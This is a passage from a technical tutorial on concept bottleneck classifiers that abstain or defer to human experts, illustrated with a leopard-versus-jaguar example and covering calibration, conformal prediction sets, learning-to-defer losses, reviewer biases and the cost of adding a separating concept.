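$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) = w_{\text{yes}}\, P(\text{yes is true} \mid \bar{y} > 1-\tau) + w_{\text{no}}\, P(\text{no is true} \mid \bar{y} < \tau),$$

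where $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the shares of yes and no among the answers. By calibration, the first probability on the right is an average of estimates that all exceed $1-\tau$, so it exceeds $1-\tau$ too. The same holds for the other probability, because every estimate below $\tau$ leaves more than $1-\tau$ for no. The two weights add up to 1, so the total can't fall below $1-\tau$.

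This guarantee applies to accuracy averaged over all answers, not to accuracy within each class. If only 10% of the spotted cats were jaguars, a calibrated safeguard would label all of them "not a jaguar", which would be right at least 90% of the time but wrong for every jaguar.

### Passing on the detector's doubt

Rounding the detector's probabilities to yes or no would hide its doubt. Joren and colleagues instead run the label predictor on every possible profile $c$ and average the results, weighting each profile by its probability:

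$$f(p) = \sum_{c \in \{0,1\}^m} f(c) \prod_{k=1}^{m} p_k^{c_k}(1-p_k)^{1-c_k}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of concept $k$, and $m$ is the number of concepts. With five concepts, the full sum requires 32 runs of the label predictor. With many concepts, a random sample of profiles can replace the full sum.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat in deep shadow, and the coat pattern is treated as a single concept with a 0.7 chance of stripes. A CBM that rounds this value would assign "tiger" a probability of 1. Averaging over the possible coat patterns instead gives "tiger" a probability of 0.7, "leopard" $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ and "jaguar" 0.12. Predicting "tiger" would therefore have a 0.3 chance of error, so the safeguard abstains.

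The formula multiplies the concept probabilities, which assumes that the concepts are independent given the image. The actual big-cat list has separate concepts for stripes and spots, and these exclude each other. With 0.7 for stripes and 0.3 for spots, the formula would put 42% of the weight on coats that have both patterns or neither. The training data contains no such animals, so the label predictor's output for those profiles could be anything.

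### What confirming a concept can achieve

People have limited time, so Joren and colleagues rank the concepts by how much confirming each one would be expected to change the class probability. Let $q$ be the probability of a concept, and let $f(1)$ and $f(0)$ be the class probabilities if a person confirms that the concept is present or absent. The result will be $f(1)$ with probability $q$ and $f(0)$ with probability $1-q$, and the variance of this outcome is

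$$\text{Gain} = q(1-q)\,\big(f(1)-f(0)\big)^2.$$

The system confirms the concept with the largest gain, then the next largest, until it has used up its budget.

When the question is whether the cat in shadow is a tiger, confirming the coat pattern has a gain of $0.7 \times 0.3 \times (1-0)^2 = 0.21$. If a person sees stripes, the classifier no longer has to abstain. Confirming the tail has no gain, even if the detector is very unsure of it, because all three species have long tails, so $f(1) = f(0)$.

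For a jaguar in full view, every $q$ is 0 or 1, so $q(1-q)$ and the gain are zero for every concept. Confirming all five concepts would leave the probability of "jaguar" at 0.4, and the safeguard would still abstain. A real detector is never completely certain, so the computed gain may be slightly positive. If $q$ were 0.99 for "spotted coat", the gain would be about 0.0016, and confirming that concept could use up part of the budget without resolving anything.

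Joren and colleagues tested the system on melanoma images from Derm7pt, after splitting the seven checklist criteria into 17 yes-or-no concepts. The table shows coverage at a threshold of 0.05, which is intended to give 95% selective accuracy. The ordinary CBM has the same detector and label predictor but doesn't pass on the detector's uncertainty.

| Confirmation budget | None | 10% | 20% | 50% |
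|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, random concepts confirmed | 0.0% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| Safeguard, concepts with the largest gain confirmed | 4.3% | 38.57% | 52.86% | 70.00% |

Choosing which concepts to confirm matters more here than propagating the detector's uncertainty. The test set was small, though. The percentages are all consistent with a total of 70 images, so 4.3% would be three images and 52.86% would be 37. On the related task of detecting any skin cancer in the same photographs, coverage at this threshold stayed at zero for every budget.

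The results also do not show how many of the remaining abstentions could be resolved by confirming more concepts. Over half of the melanomas in Derm7pt have a profile that also occurs with another diagnosis, and a doctor who confirmed every criterion would leave that profile unchanged.

*Measuring What Matters* counted such leftover abstentions on an artificial task. The classifier must decide whether an image of a completed Sudoku grid is valid, with 99% selective accuracy. It uses 27 concepts, which record whether each row, column and block contains every digit exactly once. On clear images, an ordinary network reached 2.6% coverage and a CBM reached 79.8%. After people verified every concept on the grids that the CBM had deferred, its coverage rose to 88.5%.

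For three of the four concept-based designs, 38% to 49% of the deferred boards stayed deferred even after full confirmation. The label predictors had learned the rule imperfectly and remained unsure about boards that broke only a few constraints. No concept was missing, because the 27 concepts fully determine whether a board is valid. An abstention that remains after full confirmation can therefore come from a poor label predictor as well as from an incomplete concept list.

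The benchmark also subtracts the human effort from the coverage:

$$\text{work saved} = \text{coverage} - \text{average share of concepts that a person verifies}.$$

By this measure, verifying every concept on the deferred boards reduced the work the CBM saved from 79.8% to 74.5%. In the more extreme case of the big cats, verifying all five concepts for the 500 spotted cats would leave coverage at 50% and add verification work of 50%, so the classifier would save no work.

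### When the image contains more than the concepts

The averaging formula also assumes that the class and the image are independent given the concepts, so $P(y \mid c)$ can replace $P(y \mid c, x)$. This assumption is concept sufficiency, which the big-cat list violates.

A missing concept doesn't necessarily break the guarantee. Across all clear photographs of spotted cats, 40% show jaguars, so an estimate of 0.4 is calibrated even though it is never right for an individual animal. The safeguard abstains more often than it would with a complete list of concepts, but the answers it gives stay reliable.

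The safeguard can make more errors than expected if the detector's uncertainty is related to the species. Suppose 100 of the photographs were taken at night and the detector gives each a 0.45 chance of showing a spotted coat. This is correct on average, because 45 show spotted cats and 55 show tigers. The safeguard calculates a probability of $0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.18$ for "jaguar", which is below 0.2, and outputs "not a jaguar". But if the night photographs come from a zoo that has no leopards, all 45 spotted cats are jaguars, and 45% of these outputs are wrong instead of the expected 18%.

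The final class probability can be miscalibrated even if each part of the model is calibrated separately. It is safer to check that probability on images with known classes. Joren and colleagues mention a version of this, which treats the output only as a confidence score and uses a separate set of images to set the threshold for abstaining. They also acknowledge that an ordinary network that can abstain may be better if the concepts leave out much of the relevant information.

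### Answering "leopard or jaguar"

A classifier that abstains on a spotted cat discards the information that the animal isn't a tiger. It could instead give a set of possible classes. Conformal prediction builds such sets with a guaranteed error rate and works with any classifier.

The method needs a calibration set of labelled images that the classifier did not train on. Each image gets a score for how badly its true class fits the prediction, often $s(x,y) = 1 - P(y \mid x)$. The cutoff is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when the $n$ calibration scores are sorted in ascending order. For a new image, the method returns every class whose score is no higher than the cutoff. This set includes the true class with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided that the new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

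If the 1,000 cat photographs are the calibration set, the 500 tigers score 0, the 300 leopards 0.4 and the 200 jaguars 0.6. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 901st lowest score, which is 0.6. A spotted cat then gets the answer "leopard or jaguar" and a striped cat gets "tiger".

For $\alpha = 0.25$, the cutoff is the 751st score, which is 0.4. Every spotted cat now gets the answer "leopard". The answers are right 80% of the time, above the required 75%, but they are wrong for every jaguar.

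This happens on real data too. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested conformal prediction on 15 datasets with a rare class, such as fraudulent payments. On the most unbalanced datasets, the prediction sets included the true class for fewer than 1% of the rare cases, although the overall rate met its target. Calculating a separate cutoff for each class raised the rate for rare classes by 61.7 percentage points on average. For the big cats, separate cutoffs would be 0 for tigers, 0.4 for leopards and 0.6 for jaguars, so every spotted cat would get "leopard or jaguar" even with $\alpha = 0.25$.

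*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) builds the same idea into the abstention rule. The user sets a maximum error rate for each of two classes. The method finds a region of plausible inputs for each class and abstains where the regions overlap, which it keeps as small as possible. With leopards and jaguars, the spotted profile has to be in both regions, since leaving it out of one would give that species a 100% error rate. The classifier therefore abstains on every spotted cat, even if only 10% of them are jaguars and Chow's rule would predict "leopard".

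The guarantee for sets doesn't carry over directly to single answers. In two-class tasks, a set can contain both classes, one class or none. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat a set with both classes as an abstention due to ambiguity, and an empty set as an abstention because the input is unlike anything seen before. Sets with both classes are never wrong and empty sets always are, so if $\varepsilon$ is the overall error rate, the error rate of the single answers is

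$$\sigma = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{single})}.$$

For example, suppose 1,000 images produce 500 sets with both classes, 490 with one class and 10 empty sets, at an overall error rate of 5%. The empty sets account for 10 of the 50 expected errors. The other 40 fall among the 490 single answers, so their error rate is about 8%, compared with 5% overall. The formula is exact when the true class is revealed after each prediction, but needs a correction when the calibration set is fixed.

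*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) applies conformal prediction inside a CBM. Its label predictor stores one typical yes-or-no concept profile per class and scores each class by the distance between that profile and the predicted concepts. If leopards and jaguars have the same stored profile, their distances are always equal, so a prediction set contains either both species or neither.

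With a target of 95%, Zhang and colleagues' sets for Derm7pt included the right diagnosis 94.4% of the time but listed 3.4 of the five possible diagnoses on average, which is little help to a doctor. On the bird photographs, the method returned an empty set for 53.3% of the images. The reported accuracy of 95.0% must leave these out, because an empty set can't contain the right species. If they are included, fewer than half of the photographs got a set containing the right species. Zhang and colleagues note that the model was much less accurate on the test images than on the training images.

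Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, build one set of plausible concept profiles and another of plausible classes, then keep only the classes that follow from some profile in the first set. The full guarantee for classes deduced from concepts requires that the true concepts determine the true class. If the rule for the big cats maps a spotted coat only to "leopard", the consistency check will remove "jaguar" from a correct set of "leopard or jaguar". A rule that allows either species would avoid this mistake.

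A class hierarchy offers another way to give a partial answer. The classifier adds up the probabilities of the species in each group and names the smallest group whose total is high enough. "Spotted big cat" has a probability of 1 for every spotted cat in the example. The hierarchy must contain a suitable group, though. Tigers, leopards and jaguars all belong to the genus *Panthera*, so with a zoological hierarchy that goes straight from species to genus, the classifier would answer *Panthera*, which doesn't rule out a tiger.

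Whether a partial answer is better than none depends on its use. "Leopard or jaguar" is enough for someone deciding whether to keep livestock indoors, but not for someone counting jaguars.

### Which animals go without an answer

The big-cat classifier's 50% coverage is an average of 100% for tigers and zero for leopards and jaguars. The overall figures show only that it answers half of the time and is always right when it answers. A wildlife survey based on its answers would report 500 tigers and no leopards or jaguars.

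Joren and colleagues warn that abstention can widen such differences between groups, and that the source of the differences may be hard to find because it could be the concept labels, the model or both. Reporting coverage separately for each class would reveal the gap in this example, but it requires knowing the true species in the photographs on which the classifier abstained.

How often the classifier abstains also depends on where it is used. In a reserve with only leopards and jaguars, it would abstain on every photograph. If the mix of the two species stays the same, the penalty of 2 for abstaining is still lower than the average penalty of 4 for guessing "leopard".

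Singh and colleagues calculate this kind of break-even cost for human review by dividing the saving from fewer errors by the share of cases reviewed. For the original 1,000 cats, abstaining reduces the cost of errors by an average of 2 per photograph and sends half of the photographs to a person, so review is worthwhile up to a cost of $2/0.5 = 4$ per reviewed photograph. Mistakes by the reviewer would lower that limit. If no one reviews the 500 photographs, the jaguars stay uncounted, as they did when the classifier called them leopards.

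## Deferring to a person

When the big-cat classifier abstains on a spotted cat, the penalty in this example is 2, regardless of who handles the photograph afterwards. When it defers, it passes the photograph to a particular person, and the penalty depends on that person's fee and mistakes. Deferring to a zoologist who can see the coat carries a smaller penalty than abstaining. If the person sees only the five concept values, the penalty is larger than for calling every spotted cat a leopard.

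### The person's mistakes and fee

In learning to defer, a classifier learns to decide, for each input, whether to name a class or leave the decision to a person. Madras and colleagues proposed this in 2018, according to *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025). Work on abstention usually sets in advance a fixed penalty for giving no answer. Madras and colleagues instead based the penalty on the person's errors, so the classifier may keep a case it is unsure about if the person would probably do worse.

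Let $m$ be the classifier's output, which is either a class or the deferral symbol $\bot$. Let $h$ be the person's answer and $y$ the true class. The loss on one input is

$$\mathbb{1}[m \neq \bot]\,\mathbb{1}[m \neq y] + \mathbb{1}[m = \bot]\,\big(\mathbb{1}[h \neq y] + \kappa\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa$ is the person's fee divided by the cost of a wrong answer. If $a(x)$ is the chance that the person is right on input $x$, deferring costs $1 - a(x) + \kappa$ on average, and answering costs $1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$. Deferring is therefore better when

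$$a(x) - \kappa > \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

For the big cats, a wrong answer costs 10 and the fee for asking a person is 1, so $\kappa$ is 0.1. The classifier's best guess on a spotted cat is right 60% of the time, so asking a person is better than guessing only if the person is right more than 70% of the time. Abstaining costs 2, so the person has to be right more than 90% of the time for asking to be better than abstaining too. The classifier is always right on tigers, so asking a person about them is never worth the fee.

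### A loss that training can use

A network learns by following the slope of its loss, but this loss is mostly flat because a small change in the network's scores usually leaves its decision the same. The loss jumps when the decision changes. Pugnana and colleagues note that minimising this loss directly is NP-hard even in simple settings, which means no known method is fast on every large problem. Training therefore uses a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. A surrogate is consistent if every model that minimises it also minimises the real loss.

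Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived a consistent surrogate in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They treat deferral as one more class and extend the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$-\ln p_y - \mathbb{1}[h = y]\,\ln p_\bot.$$

The first term rewards the network for giving probability to the true class, and the second for giving probability to deferral whenever the person was right. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to how often each option is right. Among spotted cats, "leopard" is right 60% of the time, "jaguar" 40%, and deferring to a particular zoologist 95%. Dividing these rates by their sum gives probabilities of 0.31, 0.21 and 0.49, so the classifier defers.

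This version ignores the fee, and a person who is right 60% of the time would tie with "leopard". Pugnana and colleagues use a later version that includes it:

$$-\ln p_y - (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{1}[h = y]\,\ln p_\bot - \kappa\,\mathbb{1}[h \neq y] \sum_{k} \ln p_k,$$

where the sum runs over the real classes. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the options on a spotted cat have these weights:

| Option | Person right 95% of the time | Person right 60% of the time |
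|---|---|---|
| "Leopard" | 0.605 | 0.64 |
| "Jaguar" | 0.405 | 0.44 |
| "Tiger" | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Defer | 0.855 | 0.54 |

The classifier picks the option with the largest weight, so it defers to the first person and not to the second. In general, it defers when $(1-\kappa)\,a > \max_y P(y \mid x) + \kappa(1-a)$. The $\kappa a$ terms cancel, which leaves the rule for the original loss.

Both surrogates need the person's answers to the training photographs. A classifier that learned from one zoologist's answers may defer the wrong cases when a different zoologist takes over.

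### What the person can see

Deferring a spotted cat to a zoologist who views the photograph and is right 95% of the time has an expected loss of $1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 1.5$, where 1 is the loss for asking and 10 is the loss for a wrong answer. If the classifier names the tigers and defers the other 500 photographs to the zoologist, 97.5% of all the answers are right.

Now suppose the same zoologist receives only the concept list: a spotted coat, four legs, claws and a long tail. The zoologist knows about rosettes but cannot see the coat, so the best answer is "leopard", which is right 60% of the time. The expected cost is $1 + 0.4 \times 10 = 5$, compared with 4 if the classifier makes the same guess itself. The accuracy ceiling applies to anyone who has only the concepts, however much they know about cats.

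Deferral helps only if the person has evidence or knowledge that the concepts don't capture. The photograph is the obvious source, but a ranger who knows the camera is in Brazil could identify a wild spotted cat from the concept list alone.

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, let the system choose both the expert and the extra information that the expert receives. The total loss is the expected loss from errors plus a fee for the expert and another for the information. Extra information is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss from errors by more than its fee, so its value depends on who receives it. For example, if all the cats are wild, the continent determines the species. Giving the continent to the zoologist with the photograph is worth a fee of at most 0.5 per cat, because the zoologist's expected loss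 from errors is only 0.5 without it. For someone with only the concept list, it is worth up to 4.

### Deferring a concept or the class

Pugnana and colleagues used learning to defer in CBMs. In their Deferring CBM, each concept has its own predictor, which takes the image as input and can output yes, no or $\bot$. If it outputs $\bot$, a person supplies the concept value. The class predictor takes the resulting concept values as input and can also output $\bot$, in which case a person names the class. The training objective is the sum of the surrogate losses for all the concepts and the class.

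Their proof that the sum is consistent holds only if each predictor has its own parameters and the class error does not affect the concept predictors. They therefore train the parts independently, which also limits leakage.

Deferring the class can separate a leopard from a jaguar, because the zoologist's answer bypasses the class predictor and becomes the output. Deferring a concept has the same limit as confirming one. Even if the zoologist supplies all five values correctly, the class predictor receives the same profile for both species. The zoologist may have noticed the spots inside the rosettes, but none of the five concepts covers them.

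The decision to defer the class still depends only on the concepts, so the system has to defer every spotted cat or none. This matters if the photographs vary in quality. Suppose 100 of the 500 photographs are unclear, and the zoologist is right on 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the unclear ones. Deferring them all costs 2.2 per cat. A system that could detect unclear photographs would defer the 400 clear ones and guess on the rest, which would reduce the cost to 2.0 per cat.

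### Results with incomplete concepts

CIFAR-10H provides the most direct test. It contains 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with class labels from real people. Pugnana and colleagues added 16 broad concepts, which cannot separate deer from cats. People had not labelled these concepts, so the simulated person always got them right. With no fee for deferral, accuracy was as follows:

| What the system can defer | Accuracy |
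|---|---|
| Concepts and class | 98.4% |
| Class only | 91.9% |
| Concepts only | 90.7% |
| Class only, in an ordinary network without concepts | 94.7% |

The classes are equally common in this dataset. If deer and cats are the only classes that share a profile, the accuracy ceiling is 90%, close to the 90.7% from deferring concepts alone. A system that deferred exactly the deer and cats would name the class for 80% of images, and the full system did so for 81.6%. These figures suggest that it learned to defer the two classes its concepts could not separate.

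The comparison with the ordinary network is less convincing because the full system received free and perfect concept values, which no real person would supply. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the Deferring CBM fell to 82.9%, about the level of a CBM that never defers and below the ordinary network's 87.8%.

Pugnana and colleagues also used a synthetic dataset of 1,000 examples, in which they could set how often the simulated person was right. With a person who never erred, the results depended on the fee:

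| Fee ($\kappa$) | Accuracy | Classes the model named | Concept values the model supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 30.1% | 8.2% |
| 0.10 | 98.0% | 65.2% | 24.1% |
| 0.15 | 95.0% | 83.3% | 35.9% |
| 0.20 | 88.6% | 94.7% | 48.2% |
| 0.50 | 83.0% | 100% | 100% |

The high accuracies require a lot of human work. With a penalty of 0.15 for each question to the person, the person names the class for one input in six but also supplies almost two thirds of the concept values. The experiments set the same penalty for asking about a concept as for asking about a class, which Pugnana and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. For a spotted cat, asking the zoologist for the species takes one question, while asking for all the concepts takes five and still doesn't determine the species.

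When the system could defer only concepts, with no penalty for deferring, every concept value was right but class accuracy was still only 91% to 93%, so better concept values could not fix the remaining errors. Some of these errors may come from training the class predictor on just 800 examples rather than from missing concepts.

On the bird photographs in CUB, the simulated person always knew the species but made mistakes on concepts, based on how unsure the original annotators had been. When the penalty for deferring was 0.05 or less, the system left almost every class decision to this person. It made 74.6% of class decisions itself at a penalty of 0.10, and 88.9% at 0.50. Letting the system defer concepts as well as the class did not clearly help, because the person's concept values were unreliable.

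Individual photographs show when each kind of deferral is useful. In one photograph of a sparrow, grass partly covered the underparts. The system deferred five of the 112 concepts to a person, including features of the underparts, and the person's answers corrected the prediction. In other photographs, the relevant parts were not visible, and the system left the species to the person because correcting the concepts would not have settled which species it was.

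### Choosing between the model, the person and both

He, Zou and colleagues (2025) added a third option in *DeCoDe*, which is to combine the model's prediction with the person's answer. A selector uses the concepts to choose the model, the person or both. The penalty is the same for choosing the person alone as for choosing both.

He et al. label the selector's training examples "model" if the model is right, "person" if only the person is right, and "both" if neither is right. This rule works badly for classes that share a profile. Suppose the model classifies every spotted cat as a leopard. The rule then labels the 300 leopards "model" and about 190 jaguars "person". The selector receives the same concepts for all of them, so it would learn to pick "model" every time. The rule ignores the zoologist's correct answers on leopards, whereas Mozannar and Sontag's loss counts every correct answer.

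He and colleagues also train on the final class error, offer a softer version of the labels, and let the model use information outside the named concepts. Any of these could change the outcome.

The experiments covered birds, skin lesions and faces, and used simulated experts whose labels were wrong at rates from 10% to 50%. Random label noise is a convenient way to simulate people, but it makes mistakes as likely on an easy case, such as a tiger, as on a hard one, such as a jaguar. Real people make more mistakes on hard cases, which are the ones a classifier hands over to them.

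### People and models can fail on the same cases

An expert's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the deferred cases. An expert who is right on 85% of the big-cat photographs could be right on every tiger but only 70% of the spotted cats. Deferring to that expert costs 4 per spotted cat, the same as guessing. If the mistakes were spread evenly, as in the simulations, deferring would cost 2.5.

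In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where people could fix a model's mistakes. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the same questions, which covered factual knowledge, long documents and deception. The people's majority vote was right on 49.9% of the test questions, and the model was right on 68.9%. The majority vote was right and the model wrong on only 8.9%, so even a perfect choice between the two on each question could have improved on the model's accuracy by at most about 9 percentage points.

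Routing questions by the model's confidence gained 0.4 points. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should answer. On the questions where it was least confident, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%, so sending those questions to people would have made the results worse.

The study recruited non-specialists from an online platform, and some of its questions were at graduate level or beyond. A zoologist looking at rosettes has a much clearer advantage over a classifier that doesn't use them. But the study shows why designers of a deferral system should measure people's accuracy on the cases it sends them.

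### Explanations that fit both answers

A reviewer may also see the classifier's suggestion, "leopard", and the concept values behind it, which are the same for a jaguar. A reviewer who checks these values against the photograph will find no mistake and may accept the suggestion without looking at the rosettes.

Suppose the zoologist accepts "leopard" without a closer look for a share $s$ of the spotted cats and is right 95% of the time on the rest. The cost per cat is

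$$1 + 10\,\big(0.4s + 0.05(1-s)\big) = 1.5 + 3.5s.$$

Deferring becomes worse than abstaining once the zoologist accepts one suggestion in seven without checking, and worse than using the classifier's own guess at about five in seven.

Xu and colleagues tested something similar, but with written explanations instead of concepts. On the questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, with a short argument for each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was right, but only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. People mostly gained by adopting correct suggestions and rarely caught the model's errors.

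For a spotted cat, it is probably safer to show the person the photograph and ask for the species before revealing any suggestion. Telling the person that the concepts fit both species would also direct attention to what the concept list leaves out. Xu and colleagues did not test either change.

### How people judged deferred galaxies

Even without a suggestion, the choice of cases to defer can affect how well people judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy photographs that a deferral method had handed over as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each kind. In the other two groups, 90% of the images were of one kind. The images for all groups came from the same two pools, and participants got no feedback on their answers during the task.

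| Group | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 75% | 72% |
| 90% smooth | 65% | 62% |
| 10% smooth | 66% | 79% |

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common in their group. This lowered overall accuracy in the two unbalanced groups, because most of the images there were of that kind. The statistical model showed no general effect of group, only this interaction between group and kind of galaxy.

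This is the reverse of what happens in baggage screening and similar searches, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and became suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the unbalanced groups, people who changed their answer after a longer run were more likely to change it wrongly. This analysis was exploratory, and the participants were not astronomers, so specialists might react differently. Pesenti and colleagues propose several remedies, including warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

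Uneven mixes are common in practice. On chest x-rays where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images, the three deferral methods tested sent the reviewer between 38% and 48% of that class when they deferred 10% of all images. If the test images had the same mix, the rarer class would be only about 12% to 15% of what the reviewer saw. That is much more than 3.2%, but the reviewer would still face roughly the same imbalance as the galaxy volunteers.

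If a similar effect lowered the zoologist's accuracy on spotted cats from 95% to 85%, the expected loss from deferring would rise from 1.5 to 2.5, and abstaining would be better.

### More experts can weaken the classifier

Adding experts should help, since the system can always ignore the worse ones. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that a common training method does the opposite. It gives each expert a separate deferral option and adds a reward for every expert who is right. With $J$ experts, the probability that the network learns for class $y$ is

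$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_j(x)},$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the accuracy of expert $j$. The denominator grows with each expert. With one zoologist who is right 95% of the time, the network should give a spotted cat 0.31 for "leopard" and 0.21 for "jaguar", a gap of 0.10. With ten such zoologists the values are 0.057 and 0.038, and the gap is only 0.02. The order is still correct, but a network with limited training data can easily get such a small difference wrong.

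Liu and colleagues found this effect with both simulated and real experts. For photographs of dogs, they simulated experts who each specialised in a few breeds. The system's error rose from 42.7% with 4 experts to 48.0% with 20. With another common loss function, it rose from 45.8% to 66.6%. On MiceBone, a set of biomedical images labelled by real people, the error rose from 15.2% with 2 experts to 16.7% with 8.

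The proposed solution, PiCCE, rewards only one expert per training example, the one the network currently scores highest among those who were right. The sum in the denominator then becomes the chance that at least one expert is right, which cannot exceed 1. With PiCCE, the error on the dogs stayed between 41% and 43%, and on MiceBone it fell from 15.2% to 13.4% as the number of experts increased from two to eight. On Chaoyang, a second set with real labels, the error still rose from 1.2% to 2.0% with one of the two losses, but without PiCCE it rose from 1.3% to 3.4%.

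A larger pool doesn't help with spotted cats if all its members see only the concept list. Each is right at most 60% of the time, and voting cannot recover the missing evidence.

### When there are too many photographs

Deferring every spotted cat means that the zoologist reviews half of the collection. If there is time for only 200 of the 500, the classifier's concepts provide no basis for choosing which ones to send. A random 200 would contain about 80 jaguars, and the zoologist would recognise 76 of them. The classifier would label the remaining 300 cats as leopards, and the average cost would be 3 per spotted cat, twice as much as with a full review. An ordinary network could send the likely jaguars first.

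## Adding a concept that separates the classes

Each deferral of a spotted cat incurs a penalty of 1.5 and does not improve the classifier. Its makers could instead ask the zoologist once how the two species differ, add that feature to the list of concepts and train a detector for it. The feature is easy to name for leopards and jaguars. With hundreds of classes, the makers first have to work out which pairs need separating and how few new concepts can separate them.

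### The smallest set that separates every pair

The classes and concepts can be written as a table with one row per class and one column per concept. Two classes with identical rows form an unresolved pair. Adding a candidate concept resolves every pair whose two classes have different values for it, and the problem is to find the fewest candidates that together resolve all the pairs. This is a form of set cover, which no known method solves quickly in every large case. A common shortcut is to repeatedly add the candidate that resolves the most remaining pairs.

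One concept is enough to separate a single pair of classes, such as leopards and jaguars. If cheetahs join the collection, three rows are equal, because cheetahs also have a spotted coat, four legs, claws and a long tail. "Small spots inside the rosettes" separates jaguars from the other two species, but separating leopards from cheetahs requires a second concept, such as the dark line that runs from a cheetah's eye to its mouth.

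A list of $k$ yes-or-no concepts allows $2^k$ different profiles, so $n$ classes need at least $\log_2 n$ concepts, rounded up, as *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out. For 200 bird species the minimum is 8, because 7 concepts allow only 128 profiles and 8 allow 256. Likewise, if $m$ classes have the same profile under an existing list, separating them takes at least $\log_2 m$ new concepts, rounded up.

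If concept values vary within a class, the class has no single row of values to compare, so designers look at which classes a model confuses. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) ranks pairs of classes by how often an ordinary network mistakes one for the other. That ranking can miss pairs that the concepts cannot separate, since a network that uses the rosettes would not confuse a leopard with a jaguar. Comparing the network's errors with the CBM's, as described earlier, would find those pairs.

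### Why eight concepts are too few for 200 birds

With eight concepts, the minimum for 200 species, one wrong value usually turns one species' profile into another's, because 200 of the 256 possible profiles belong to a species. If each detector is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all eight values are right for only 66% of the photographs. A classifier can identify the species despite any single wrong value only if every two species' profiles differ in at least three concepts, which takes at least 12 concepts for 200 species.

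The eight concepts would also have to divide the species evenly, with each concept true of between 72 and 128 of them. The features birdwatchers rely on, such as a crest, are usually much rarer. Males and females of a species may also look different, and a branch may hide the wing.

*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) includes an artificial task for which the model needs more concepts than the bound. The data form six clusters of points in a plane and belong to two classes, so the bound is one concept. But each concept in this model has to divide the plane with a straight line, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, and the model needs at least three such lines.

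*Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that published concept lists for the 200 bird species range from 32 to 10,000 concepts. In experiments in *Concepts from Representations* (2026), accuracy was reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly stopped rising at 300, and the number needed did not depend on the number of classes. That is odd if concepts serve only to tell classes apart. These models use soft scores, which can leak information, so the plateau at 300 may reflect the size of the image representation more than the number of useful features.

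### What one new concept is worth

Suppose the makers of the big-cat classifier add "small spots inside the rosettes", and the detector gets it right 90% of the time for both species. The 500 spotted cats then divide as follows:

| Detector's output | Leopards | Jaguars | Best answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No small spots | 270 | 20 | "Leopard" | 0.93 |
| Small spots | 30 | 180 | "Jaguar" | 0.86 |

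The classifier gets 50 of the 500 wrong, so the average cost falls from 4 to 1 per spotted cat. Its accuracy on the whole collection rises from 80% to 95%. Under Chow's rule it should abstain when the chance of error is above 0.2, but the chances here are 0.07 and 0.14, so it answers every time.

The classifier now recognises 90% of the jaguars instead of none, and a survey based on its answers would count 290 leopards and 210 jaguars. The error rate is the same for both species, so the cost stays at 1 even if the mix of species changes. A user who sees "no small spots" beside a photograph of a clearly marked jaguar can now correct that mistake.

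Labelling the photographs and retraining the classifier have a price, though. If they cost 3,000 once, the concept pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{3{,}000}{\text{old cost per cat} - \text{new cost per cat}}$$

spotted cats:

| Earlier response | Cost per spotted cat | Spotted cats needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "leopard" | 4 | 1,000 |
| Abstain | 2 | 3,000 |
| Defer to the zoologist | 1.5 | 6,000 |

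Adding the concept would cost 3,500 in total, while sending all 500 images of spotted cats to the zoologist costs 750. The concept is therefore not worth adding for the original collection alone, but it makes sense for a network of cameras that will run for years.

The result depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. If it is right 60% of the time or less, the best answer is "leopard" whatever it outputs, so the new concept makes no difference. At 85%, relying on the concept alone costs an average of 1.5 per cat, the same as deferring every cat to the zoologist. If the classifier instead names the cats in which the detector finds no small spots and defers the others, the average cost falls to about 1.25.

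### Asking experts and language models

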